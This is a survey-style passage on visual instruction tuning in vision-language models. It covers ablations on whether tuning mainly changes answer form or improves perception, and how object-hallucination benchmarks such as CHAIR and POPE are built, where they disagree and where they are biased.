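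InstructBLIP gives the instruction to the Q-Former as well as to the language model. The Q-Former's learned queries first exchange information with the instruction through self-attention. They then draw on the encoder's output through cross-attention, so what they extract can depend on the instruction. The encoder and the language model stay frozen during tuning, so everything InstructBLIP learns at this stage has to reach the language model through the Q-Former's output vectors.

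Dai and colleagues tested this design by tuning a version whose Q-Former did not receive the instruction. The table compares its results with those of BLIP-2 and the full InstructBLIP, all with FlanT5-XL.

| Held-out dataset | BLIP-2 | Tuned, Q-Former without the instruction | Tuned, Q-Former with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (reasoning about photographs) | 44.0 | 45.9 | 48.4 |
| ScienceQA (questions with images) | 54.9 | 63.4 | 70.4 |
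| IconQA (abstract diagrams) | 45.5 | 45.8 | 50.0 |
| VizWiz (questions from blind people) | 29.8 | 25.1 | 32.7 |
| iVQA (video) | 40.4 | 47.5 | 53.1 |

On GQA, ScienceQA and iVQA, tuning with the old kind of Q-Former produced about half the full gain. On IconQA it produced almost none, and on VizWiz the tuned model did worse than BLIP-2. The 15.0% average gain therefore comes from both the instruction data and the new connector.

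With Vicuna-7B, removing the instruction from the Q-Former lowered the score by 15.4 points on iVQA and by 1.0 to 5.3 points on the other four datasets. Dropping the square-root sampling of datasets had a smaller effect. It lowered scores by at most 4.4 points with either language model and made little difference on IconQA.

These results suggest that some of InstructBLIP's improvement came from passing more relevant visual information to the language model. But the Q-Former's vectors also act as a kind of prompt, so the improvement could instead have come from hints they carried about the form of the answer.

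### Tests by other groups

People who could see the images also preferred instruction-tuned models, though less strongly than LLaVA's judge did. In LVLM-eHub's online arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and voted for the better answer. Xu and colleagues converted the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. In a June 2023 ranking of eight models, BLIP-2 came last with 949 points, behind seven models with visual instruction tuning, including LLaVA (1,010) and InstructBLIP (1,004).

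LLaVA's 60-point Elo lead over BLIP-2 corresponds to winning about 59% of the time, a much weaker preference than scores of 67.3 and 38.1 would suggest. The ratings are rough, because even the larger of the two published rankings used only 1,425 votes, about 50 for each pair of models, and about 22% of the votes were for "both are bad".

In LVLM-eHub, 15 people also rated the models' plans for household tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. LLaVA's plans scored higher than BLIP-2's for reasonableness (3.70 against 2.78) and feasibility (3.82 against 2.88), but lower for conciseness (1.86 against 3.25). The raters marked the tuned model's plans down for their extra length but still found them more useful.

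OpenFlamingo also does badly when the judge is given the image. In *MLLM-Bench* (2023), GPT-4V compared the models' answers, and OpenFlamingo had an average win rate of 0.04, compared with 0.65 for LLaVA-v1.6-34B. This version of LLaVA is newer and much larger than OpenFlamingo, so the result is weak evidence of how much of the gap is due to tuning.

LVLM-eHub's results on standard datasets are less favourable to tuning. Most of the tuned models did worse than BLIP-2 at answering questions about images, and InstructBLIP trailed BLIP-2 on some of its own held-out datasets. On VSR, BLIP-2 scored 63.6% and InstructBLIP scored 41.3%. Xu and colleagues argue that InstructBLIP overfitted its training tasks. But they compared a BLIP-2 built on FlanT5-XL with an InstructBLIP built on Vicuna, whereas Dai and colleagues kept the language model the same. InstructBLIP's VSR score is also below chance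 for true-or-false questions, so some of its answers may have been marked wrong because they were in an unexpected form.

The best-controlled repeat of LLaVA's ablation is by Xu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Flan*. They began with a LLaVA-style captioning model and tuned it in two steps, testing it at each point:

| Training so far | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Bench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 32.4 | 45.0 | 936 |
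| Plus 1.66 million examples of 187 tasks from academic datasets | 38.5 | 69.8 | 1,538 |
| Plus 1,000 examples from LLaVA's GPT-4-written data | 78.3 | 67.6 | 1,491 |

MM-Bench and MME test a range of visual abilities with questions that have short, fixed answers. The first step greatly improved scores on both but barely changed the LLaVA-Bench score. The second step doubled the LLaVA-Bench score and slightly lowered the other two.

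This confirms the main finding of the LLaVA paper under better conditions. The language model had already had extensive training on visual tasks before the second step, so extra training can't explain the jump, and 1,000 examples were enough to produce it. The same table also confirms the worry about LLaVA-Bench. A model can become much better at answering factual questions about images while its score hardly changes, if its answers stay short. A rise in the score therefore indicates assistant-like answers and can't by itself show better grounding.

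Visual instructions may not be the only way to get such answers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Do we Really Need Visual Instructions?*, trained a model called ViFT on image captions and text-only instructions, with no instructions about images. To combine the two skills, they process each request once with the image and once without it. In the upper half of the language model's layers, they then add the two sets of internal vectors for the words of the request:

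$$h' = \alpha\, h(\text{image}, \text{request}) + \beta\, h(\text{request})$$

On LLaVA-Bench, ViFT used $\alpha = 1.0$ and $\beta = 0.15$, so the text-only vectors pushed the model only slightly towards carrying out the request. It scored 82.2, slightly above the 81.0 of LLaVA-OneVision, which had conventional visual instruction tuning. Without the added vectors, ViFT scored 59.1, still a little above the 57.2 that Liu, Zhou and colleagues report for the original 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. However, ViFT had a newer language model, and many of its captions were detailed ones written by GPT-4V, so it had already been trained to write at length about images.

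## What the tuning teaches: the form of answers or better sight

In the Vision-Flan experiment, 1,000 examples doubled a captioning model's score on LLaVA-Bench. Liu and colleagues also found that LLaVA-1.5 kept more than 98% of its performance when they trained it on a random half of its tuning mixture. These amounts of data seem small for teaching a model to see better, but they make more sense if the language model was already an assistant before anyone attached an image encoder, and tuning mainly gets it to behave like one when the input includes an image.

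On that view, tuning mostly changes the form of the answers. Alternatively, it may also improve perception, so that answers contain more correct information about the image. Because LLaVA's encoder is frozen, any improvement in perception would have to come from the connector and the language model making better use of the same image vectors.

### An assistant before the images arrive

Some assistant behaviour carries over from text. All of LLaVA-1.5's image instructions are in English, but its tuning mixture also includes 40,000 text-only conversations, some in other languages. The larger version of the model scored 63.6% on a Chinese translation of MMBench, compared with 56.7% for Qwen-VL-Chat, which had been tuned on Chinese instructions about images.

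The idea is older than LLaVA. In *I can't believe there's no images!*, Gu, Clark and Kembhavi (2022) trained captioning and visual question answering models on text alone, then tested them on images. This worked because encoders like CLIP give an image and its caption similar vectors. The models performed nearly as well as ones trained on images.

Tu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *MLAN*, tested the transfer more systematically. They built LLaVA-style captioning models on two Llama models that had not been instruction-tuned, even on text. On two yes-or-no tests, these models answered only "yes" or only "no". LLaVA-1.5 did better at the same stage, probably because its language model, Vicuna, was already a trained chatbot.

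Tu and colleagues then tuned each model on 186,000 examples and varied the share that were text-only. The smaller Llama model's average score on five image benchmarks was 42.6 before tuning. It rose to 57.5 when 6% of the examples were text-only, and to 59.1 when 75% were. The larger model's corresponding scores were 49.6, 59.5 and 62.3. So models tuned on about 46,500 image examples did at least as well as those tuned on about 175,000. Text-only examples can't improve a model's use of image vectors, so they must have helped in some other way. But they couldn't fully replace image examples, since image scores peaked and then slipped as the text share grew, and some image tasks gained nothing from text-only tuning.

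Training one network to caption images and follow text instructions is evidently not enough to make it use the two abilities together. ViFT was trained this way, without any visual instructions. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that its abilities did not combine in ordinary use, so they had to add the two sets of internal vectors.

ViFT was also weaker where perception matters more. It beat LLaVA-OneVision by 24.0 to 18.1 on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images, but lost by 48.4 to 58.7 on the general visual questions in MathVista. Adding a small set of simple questions about images to its training raised its score on those general questions to 53.9. Visual instructions therefore seem to supply something that captions and text instructions don't, although these scores can't show whether it is better perception or practice at answering questions about images.

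### Tuning with the images withheld

If much of what tuning teaches is form, a model should be able to learn the form without any images. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Learning to See Before Seeing* and called it blind visual instruction tuning. They used two language models they had trained themselves, one on a text mixture chosen for language tasks and one on a "balanced" mixture with more code, mathematics and academic writing.

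The blind method first trains the model on the text of the visual instruction data, without the images, and then applies standard tuning with the images. The comparison models had only the standard tuning.

| Type of test | Language mixture | Language mixture, blind stage added | Balanced mixture | Balanced mixture, blind stage added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions about images | 46.92 | 48.16 | 49.59 | 50.90 |
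| Science, mathematics and other knowledge | 28.35 | 30.30 | 29.02 | 31.25 |
| Reading text and charts | 21.49 | 20.77 | 23.63 | 22.60 |
| Counting, depth and spatial questions | 46.31 | 47.01 | 46.59 | 47.32 |
| Overall | 37.32 | 38.20 | 38.64 | 39.56 |

Han and colleagues reasoned that once a model had learned the format, the second stage could focus on vision. The results only partly fit this. Performance improved most on knowledge questions but got worse on reading text and charts, where the answer usually has to come from the image. Han and colleagues conclude that part of the gain is a shortcut, because the blind first stage also makes the model better at answering from the question and general knowledge.

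The scoring supports their interpretation. Han and colleagues used a lenient parser that finds the chosen option inside a free-form reply, so "The image features a car driving down the street" counts as choosing "a car". A model that had only learned to reply in the expected format would therefore gain little. But the comparison lacks a run with the same amount of extra training with images, so some of the 0.9-point overall gain may come from more training.

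Han and colleagues advise against making the method standard practice, since a model should point out that an image is missing instead of answering as if it were there. To illustrate the problem, they asked a range of 2025 models two multiple-choice questions about absent images. Claude Opus 4.1 answered one by describing a street with buildings and trees. GPT-5 Thinking chose "a person's arm" for the other. Claude Sonnet 4 asked for the image. Two questions are too few to measure how often this happens, but the answers show that a model can respond fluently and in the correct format about an image it was never given.

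The experiment shows that some benchmark gains from visual instruction data don't depend on seeing better. We can't use it to measure what share of ordinary tuning's effect is of this kind, because the blind stage was added to ordinary tuning instead of replacing it.

### Images and text meet in the middle layers

The best evidence that tuning changes more than form comes from inside the models. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers (32 in LLaVA-7B), and each layer produces a new vector for every token. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* compares these vectors for two versions of the same prompt, one with a question and an image, and the other with the same question and a caption in place of the image. If the model extracts the same meaning from both versions, they should produce similar patterns of vectors.

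The researchers measured this with a quantity called information imbalance. For each image prompt $i$, they found the other image prompt whose vector was closest. They then ranked all the caption prompts by closeness to the caption version of $i$, and noted the rank $r_i$ of that same neighbour. With $N$ prompts, the imbalance is

$$\Delta = \frac{2}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

With 3,000 prompts, if the two sets of vectors are unrelated, the neighbour's average rank is about 1,500 and $\Delta$ is 1. If the average rank is 150, $\Delta$ is 0.1. A low $\Delta$ means that prompts close together as images are also close together as captions.

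Tuning lowered the imbalance substantially, mainly in the middle layers. In LLaVA-7B, the two versions matched best from about layer 6 to layer 13. When the researchers disrupted image processing at different depths, skipping the first six layers for the image vectors left more than 90% of the models' average performance intact, while disrupting the middle layers did the most damage.

They then tuned only some of the layers and compared the results with full tuning on 20 benchmarks. Training layers 6 to 16 of LLaVA-7B recovered 98.9% of the fully tuned model's performance, while training the other 21 layers recovered 93.7%. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, training the middle half of the layers gave 100.4% and training the outer half gave 98.0%.

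The advantage of training the middle layers tended to be larger on benchmarks where the image matters more. The researchers defined a benchmark's reliance on the image as the share of its score that a model loses when the image is removed, so a benchmark where a model scores 80 with the image and 40 without it has a reliance of 0.5. The correlation between reliance and this advantage was about 0.5 for both models.

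This is hard to explain if tuning only changes how answers look. The study's probes suggest that a model turns an answer it has already worked out into the right letter or word in its last layers, so a change of format alone should mostly involve those layers. But the comparison of vectors has a weakness, because each vector comes from the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to start its answer. Before tuning, a model given an image may be about to write a caption, while the same model given text may be about to answer the question. Some of the increased similarity could therefore come from the model attempting the same task in both cases after tuning.

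*See the Text* (2025) reports a related result in a small version of Qwen2.5-VL, where instruction tuning made the vectors for text shown as an image more like those for the same text typed normally. In this model the effect was clearest in the deeper layers, including layers 31 to 35, so where it appears may depend on the model and the task.

### Telling the model what form to use

The form of answers is easier to study than improvements in sight, because researchers can change it while keeping the images and the facts the same. The standard example of an answer in the wrong form is InstructBLIP answering only "yes" when asked for a detailed explanation.

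In the LLaVA-1.5 paper, Liu and colleagues give two reasons for this short-answer bias. Many of InstructBLIP's prompts used the form "Q: … A: …", which doesn't indicate how long the answer should be. InstructBLIP also trained only its Q-Former, whose few output vectors had to carry the visual information and also control the length of the reply. *Visual Instruction Tuning with Polite Flamingo* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the model could ignore templates that asked for a short answer, because most of its training answers were short anyway.

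LLaVA-1.5 instead adds an instruction to questions that need a short answer: "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." Multiple-choice questions get an instruction to answer with the option's letter. LLaVA's conversational data have no such instruction, so the model can learn to answer at length unless the prompt includes one.

Adding this sentence to the question about the ironing man changed the answer from LLaVA-1.5's captioning model from "The man is wearing a yellow shirt" to "Yellow". When the question was put between "Q:" and "A:" instead, the model still replied with the full sentence. The colour is the same each time, so the added sentence changed only the form of the answer.

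Liu and colleagues also measured what the sentence adds during training. GQA and MME call for short answers, while MM-Vet has open-ended questions.

| Tuning data | GQA | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's original data | not reported | 809.6 | 25.5 |
| Plus VQAv2, with short answers | 47.0 | 1,197.0 | 27.7 |
| Plus the formatting sentence | 46.8 | 1,323.8 | 26.3 |

The last step changed only the wording of the instructions. It added 127 points on MME and nothing on GQA, so the MME gain probably reflects better-formed answers more than better perception. The slight fall on MM-Vet is odd because the new wording was meant to protect longer answers, but it may be noise.

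LLaVA-1.5 can also follow format instructions that were not in its training data. VizWiz contains questions that blind people asked about their photographs, some of which can't be answered from the image. When the prompt told the model to reply "Unanswerable" in such cases, its accuracy on them rose from 11.1% to 67.8%. The instruction affected the truth of the answers as well as their form, because the model gave fewer answers that the image didn't support. The paper doesn't report how often the model also replied "Unanswerable" to questions it could have answered.

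### The multimodal alignment tax

Chen and colleagues call the damage that visual tuning does to a language model a "multimodal alignment tax". They define it as the total performance lost over $n$ tasks:

$$\Delta P = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ P_i(\text{language model}) - P_i(\text{vision-language model}) \right]$$

Here $P_i$ is performance on task $i$. They are mainly concerned with what they call politeness, which means that a reply is natural and suits the request. Training on terse answers reduces politeness.

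Their remedy is a model called Polite Flamingo, which rewrites terse answers. To train it, they spoiled well-written answers, some from LLaVA's data, for example by shortening them or removing punctuation. The model learned to restore the original from the spoiled version and the image, if there was one. It then rewrote answers from 37 datasets, and 970,000 of the rewrites passed filtering.

Chen and colleagues tuned another model on these rewritten answers and compared it with a version tuned on the originals. They scored politeness with a reward model, a network trained to predict which replies people prefer. The version tuned on the original answers scored much lower on politeness but slightly higher on accuracy, on both familiar and new datasets.

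So the form of the answers improved a lot without any gain in accuracy. The rewriting may even have caused the small loss, since Polite Flamingo sometimes changed correct answers or added things that weren't in the image, and the filters may have missed some of these errors.

### When visual tuning makes instruction following worse

Visual instruction tuning can also make a model worse at following instructions. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) tested language models on text-only tasks, such as classifying film reviews, before and after visual tuning. The prompt told the model which label to output. For a positive review, this might be "positive", a meaningless word such as "foo", or even "negative", and a model that follows instructions should output it however unnatural it is.

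They scored replies by F1, which combines precision (the share of the reply's words that belong to the correct label) and recall (the share of the label's words that appear in the reply):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

After tuning on LLaVA's data, one model answered "The sentiment of the movie review is positive" when the prompt allowed only "positive" or "negative". The scoring ignores "the", which leaves six words, only one of them correct. Precision is 1/6, recall is 1, and F1 is only 0.29, although the model classified the review correctly.

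Tuning on LLaVA's data clearly lowered F1. To find out why, Shiono and colleagues made two small datasets with the same 5,000 images. In one, each instruction stated an output format and the answer was meant to follow it. The other specified no format. Models tuned on the first dataset consistently did better, even when the researchers replaced the images with captions and tuned only the language model, so the effect doesn't depend on visual input.

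Adding the 5,000 format examples to LLaVA's data, where they made up about 3% of the total, also raised F1. Shiono and colleagues argue that the model trained on LLaVA's data alone usually produced the right label in the wrong form. This fits their results with Llama 3.1, where recall barely changed, from 66.9% without the format examples to 67.4% with them. But with Llama 2, recall rose from 49.9% to 59.8%, so the extra examples also made the model include the correct label more often.

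These results are compatible with the evidence that tuning produces assistants. LLaVA's developers compared a tuned model with a captioning model and looked at its answers about images. Shiono and colleagues compared a tuned model with the original language model and tested how strictly it followed text instructions. A tuned model can answer better than a captioning model and still follow text instructions less strictly than the original language model. The text test is also narrow, since it checks only whether the reply matches a label.

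The loss can extend to reading comprehension. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, the smaller model's score on CosmosQA, a text-only test, fell from 67.8 to 47.6 when 94% of the tuning examples had images. When 25% had images, it fell only to 64.8.

### Matching the data to the model's own style

Part of the damage may come from making a language model imitate someone else's prose. In *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions*, Jing, Fei and Lu (2025) had the language model inside each vision-language model rewrite the 158,000 conversational samples in LLaVA-1.5's tuning mixture. The model rewrote them in its own style, keeping the meaning, without seeing the images. It then reviewed its rewrites, and the researchers restored the original answer wherever a rewrite failed. They left the short-answer data unchanged.

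The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 improved on all 12 visual benchmarks. Its LLaVA-Bench score rose from 63.4 to 67.5, and its POPE score, which measures hallucination about objects, rose from 85.9 to 87.2. The rewriting model had no access to the images, so it could not correct false answers by checking them against the pictures, and the gain must have come from how the answers were written.

To check whether the rewrites were simply better prose, Jing and colleagues trained LLaVA on the version written by Qwen, the language model inside QwenVL. LLaVA then scored 63.8 on LLaVA-Bench, almost the same as with the original data. The benefit came from matching the data to the model's own style.

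Their explanation is that unfamiliar prose forces the language model to change its habits, which damages its other abilities. This can't be the full explanation, because the rewritten data also raised the POPE score slightly, from 84.1 to 85.2, when they kept the language model frozen. When the wording is already easy to predict, training may also focus less on style and more on what the image shows. In that case, data in a familiar form would improve grounding indirectly.

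Jing and colleagues also removed all the conversational data while keeping the number of training steps the same. Scores on short-answer questions stayed about the same or improved, but the LLaVA-Bench score fell from 63.4 to 50.0. The conversational data therefore mainly affect open-ended answers and contribute little to the perception that short questions test.

### What is form, what is perception, and what is still mixed

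The length and tone of answers are mostly a matter of form. Researchers can change both a great deal by rewording the training data while keeping the same images and facts, and accuracy on short questions hardly changes.

Perception also depends on the tuning data, especially for reading text and charts. Han and colleagues used a model to sort their image data, then removed either the examples it had labelled as perception or those it had labelled as reasoning. Removing perception examples did the most harm to reading text and charts and to answering general questions about images. Removing reasoning examples had little effect on those tests. But the perception group had 1.8 million examples and the reasoning group had 0.6 million, so some of the difference may reflect the amount of data removed.

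The form of answers and the model's sight are hardest to separate in long answers. Liu and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 can name an object's attribute correctly when asked directly but get it wrong in a detailed description of the same image. The visual information evidently reached the language model, so the encoder isn't the cause. The error appears only when the model writes at length, but it is still an error about the image.

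Newer tests often combine the two as well. *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (2026) gives the example of a request to describe only what the pedestrians are doing on a busy street. A model can fail to follow the instruction by mentioning the buses, or it can misread what a pedestrian is doing. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model from 2025, scored 67.3% on that paper's benchmark, but the score doesn't distinguish the two kinds of failure. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) warns of a similar problem with general benchmarks, where unstated format requirements can hide what a model can do.

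None of these experiments measures how much of ordinary tuning's benefit comes from the images. Researchers could test this by tuning two copies of a captioning model on identical questions and answers, one with the correct images and one with the images shuffled, and scoring the form and the truth of their answers separately. Any improvement in the copy tuned on shuffled images could not have come from learning to use the image.

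## How hallucination is measured, and why the measures disagree

LLaVA-Bench's ratings can't show whether tuning harms grounding, so researchers count false statements directly. Most check statements about objects, because people have already labelled the objects in large image collections such as COCO. The two standard tests, CHAIR and POPE, can rank the same models in opposite orders. The best-known evidence that tuning makes hallucination worse also depends heavily on how long the captions were.

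### CHAIR: absent objects in captions

Captioning researchers used to score a caption by its similarity to human captions, which can reward false captions. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image of a woman talking on a phone. One model said she was sitting on a bench that was not there. Its caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard similarity measure, while another model's correct caption scored 0.54.

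Their alternative, CHAIR, has a version that counts per object and a version that counts per caption:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Suppose a model writes these four captions:

| Caption | Objects mentioned | Absent from the image |
|---|---|---|
| A dog catches a frisbee. | dog, frisbee | none |
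| A man sits on a bench with a cup. | person, bench, cup | cup |
| A cat sleeps on a bed. | cat, bed | none |
| A woman cuts a pizza with a knife, next to a fork and a bottle. | person, pizza, knife, fork, bottle | fork, bottle |

Three of the 12 objects are absent, so $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 25%. Two of the four captions contain an absent object, so $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 50%. If the model had ended the last caption after "knife", the scores would have been 10% and 25%, even though it would have been no better at recognizing objects.

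CHAIR covers only the 80 object types that COCO's annotators labelled. A list of synonyms maps words such as "player" to the label "person", and an object counts as present if the annotators outlined it or a human caption mentions it. In the taxi photograph, CHAIR would check the suitcase and handbag that LLaVA-1.5 added, but not the ladder that LLaVA mentioned, because ladders are not on the list. CHAIR also doesn't measure false attributes or relations.

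The word list misses many of the objects that captions mention. Datta and Sundararaman (2025), in *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities*, checked 100 of LLaVA's captions by hand and found that matching against a word list had picked up only 59% of the objects mentioned. Adding a language model to extract the objects raised that to 100%, but it also made a few mistakes, such as treating "night" in "night scene" as an object.

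### POPE: yes-or-no questions

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, wanted a test that didn't depend on parsing captions. POPE uses 500 COCO photographs and six questions about each, in the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three of the six objects are present and three are absent. The test has three versions, which differ in how the developers chose the absent objects:

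- In the random version, they drew them at random from the objects that the image lacks.
- In the popular version, they took the objects that are most common in the whole collection.
- In the adversarial version, they took the objects that most often appear together with those in the image, such as a keyboard when the picture shows a laptop and a mouse.

The popular and adversarial versions are usually harder, because models tend to invent objects that are common or that usually go together.

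POPE's main score is F1, calculated here from precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects for which it answers "yes"). A model that always answers "yes" gets half the questions right, so its accuracy is 50%. Its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.667$$

Always answering "yes" gives an F1 of about 67 out of 100 without using the image, compared with about 50 for random guessing and 0 for always answering "no". In the 2023 study, MultiModal-GPT scored exactly 50.00 for accuracy and 66.67 for F1 on the popular and adversarial versions, and LLaVA scored only slightly higher.

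Li and colleagues argue that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. Across four prompt wordings, LLaVA's $\text{CHAIR}_i$ ranged from 10.5% to 18.8%, while its POPE score stayed between 66.7 and 68.7. But LLaVA was a poor choice for testing stability, because a model that answers "yes" to nearly everything will score about 67 however the question is worded.

### The comparison that made tuning look harmful

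The same study used CHAIR to compare instruction-tuned models on 2,000 COCO photographs, with two prompts for short captions. The percentages below are $\text{CHAIR}_s$, the share of captions that mention an object not in the photograph.

| Model | "Generate a short caption of the image" | Average length | "Provide a brief description of the given image" | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 32.7% | 64.3 | 62.7% | 90.7 |
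| mPLUG-Owl | 25.4% | 35.8 | 76.8% | 98.5 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 15.0% | 11.6 | 36.2% | 45.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 9.5% | 24.7 | 31.5% | 116.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 3.7% | 8.5 | 3.4% | 7.5 |

For comparison, Li and colleagues cite a rate of 13.0% for OSCAR, an older and smaller captioning model. LLaVA's rate was two and a half times as high, so they suggest that visual instruction tuning may make hallucination worse. They also suggest that InstructBLIP did well because much of its training data came from public datasets with short answers, not from a language model's long descriptions.

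The OSCAR figure is a weak baseline. It comes from *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which tested OSCAR on a different set of COCO images, without either prompt, after fine-tuning it on COCO captions. This trained OSCAR to write the kind of short caption that the test required. OSCAR also has a different encoder and language model from LLaVA, so the comparison can't show what tuning did to LLaVA.

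Much of the gap may come from the number of objects each model names. The difference per object is smaller, with a $\text{CHAIR}_i$ of 7.1% for OSCAR and 10.5% for LLaVA. If each named object had an independent 7.1% chance of being absent from the image, a caption naming two objects would contain an error 14% of the time, and a caption naming five would contain one 31% of the time. So if OSCAR named five objects per caption at its current error rate per object, its per-caption score would be nearly the same as LLaVA's.

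Changing the prompt from "a short caption" to "a brief description" raised LLaVA's score by 30 points, from 32.7% to 62.7%, which is more than the gap of about 20 points between LLaVA and OSCAR. InstructBLIP's score barely changed, but its captions also stayed about the same length.

Datta and Sundararaman tested the same models on the same 2,000 photographs and also recorded how much each caption covered. InstructBLIP's captions averaged 2.2 objects and covered 62% of the objects known to be in the image, while LLaVA's averaged 5.0 and covered 85%. But length can't explain every difference. MiniGPT-4's captions averaged almost as many objects as LLaVA's (4.9), yet 33% of them mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 51% of LLaVA's.

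### What happens when InstructBLIP writes at length

*HallE-Control* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced CCEval, a test that compares models on detailed captions. Each model describes 100 images from another labelled collection, Visual Genome. GPT-4 extracts the objects from each caption and matches them against the labels. CCEval reports the two CHAIR scores and coverage, the share of labelled objects that the caption mentions. The table compares CCEval with the ordinary CHAIR test, using the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA, InstructBLIP and Shikra, which has the same structure as LLaVA.

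| Model | CHAIR test: captions with an absent object | Words | CCEval: captions with an absent object | Words | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 24.1% | 42.5 | 72% | 92.3 | 32.7% |
| Shikra | 59.1% | 91.2 | 83% | 109.4 | 33.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 1.4% | 2.3 | 72% | 108.4 | 29.8% |

InstructBLIP's 1.4% came from captions of about two words, which named 0.8 objects on average. Its apparent advantage over LLaVA disappeared when it wrote about 100 words. Its rate was then the same as LLaVA's, its rate per object was slightly higher (22.3% against 19.7%), and its coverage was slightly lower.

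Caption length explains only part of the rise from 1.4% to 72%, because the images, the labels and the method of matching objects also changed. Zhai and colleagues used the prompt to control length but didn't enforce a limit. CCEval has only 100 images, so a difference of a few percentage points means little. But comparing models within CCEval is fair enough to show that InstructBLIP was no better grounded than LLaVA when both wrote long captions.

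CCEval and POPE also gave different results. On POPE's adversarial version, Shikra had an F1 of 82.3 and LLaVA 68.6, while on CCEval Shikra was no better than LLaVA and possibly worse. A model can answer direct questions about objects fairly well and still invent objects when it writes a paragraph.

A later experiment isolates the effect of caption length more cleanly. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) had LLaVA-1.5 describe the same 400 photographs with the same prompt and changed only the maximum length. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object was 28.0% with a limit of 64 tokens, 36.5% with 80 and 51.3% with 128. The share of mentioned objects that were absent also rose, from 10.7% to 17.9%, which suggests that objects named later in a caption were more likely to be absent.

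Newer models show a similar pattern. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested several, including Gemini 3 Flash, on chest X-rays and tried to predict which responses contained a hallucination from their length alone. When one response with a hallucination was compared with one without, the one with the hallucination was longer about 78% of the time. Length did not help with narrow questions, where all the answers were short.

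Comparing responses of equal length is still not quite fair unless the images are also the same. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) cropped photographs to about a third of their area and found that hallucinations appeared earlier in the captions. The same happened when they described part of the image in the prompt and asked for other details. They argue that models start to hallucinate when they run out of objects they can recognise, so 100 words about an almost empty room may require more guessing than 100 words about a busy street.

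A model can therefore look well grounded simply because it writes little. A fair comparison has to use the same images and hold both length and coverage equal. Equal length alone is not enough, because a model could write 100 words about the mood of the scene and name hardly any objects.

### Many models called LLaVA

A simpler reason POPE scores are hard to compare across papers is that "LLaVA" refers to many different models. The table lists results on POPE's random version from the 2023 studies and two later ones. *CAST* (2026) gives the number of right and wrong answers for LLaVA-1.5, which can be used to calculate the scores. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) tested LLaVA-NeXT, a later version.

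| Model | Source | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 13 billion parameters | Li and colleagues | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| LLaVA, 7 billion, tuned on 80,000 samples | Zhai and colleagues | 73.1 | 78.4 |
| LLaVA, 7 billion, tuned on 158,000 samples | Zhai and colleagues | 75.8 | 79.9 |
| LLaVA, 13 billion | Zhai and colleagues | 78.5 | 81.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | *CAST* | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna | Neuhaus and Hein | 91.9 | 91.6 |

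The two LLaVA models listed with 13 billion parameters, both published in 2023, differ by 24 points in accuracy. They use different language models, and the studies may have prompted them differently. The version that Li and colleagues tested almost always answered "yes", whereas LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 51% of these questions.

### Corrected benchmarks

POPE's labels also contain errors. Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-examine its 500 photographs and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Only 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong. In one case the annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, so a model that correctly denied seeing a motorcycle was marked wrong. Errors like this favour models that tend to answer "yes". After the corrections, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of 17 models by average F1, although the scores were close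 together.

The corrected labels don't make POPE much harder, and many recent models get more than 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions right. For *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) therefore searched a huge web collection for real photographs that lead models to report an absent object. They covered 380 kinds of object and found more than 950,000 such images, including pictures of beads in which a model reported a leopard. They turned some of these images into a harder benchmark, DASH-B. Because they looked for images on which models fail, error rates on DASH-B don't indicate how often models fail on ordinary photographs.

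Other benchmarks make it harder to score well by always answering "yes". *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) uses pairs of nearly identical prompts, one with the answer "yes" and the other "no". If a model has to get both right to score, always answering "yes" earns 0% instead of 50%. Checking the labels has also become more common. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) audited a sample of its labels and found that 95.3% of those for present objects and 99.1% of those for absent objects were valid.

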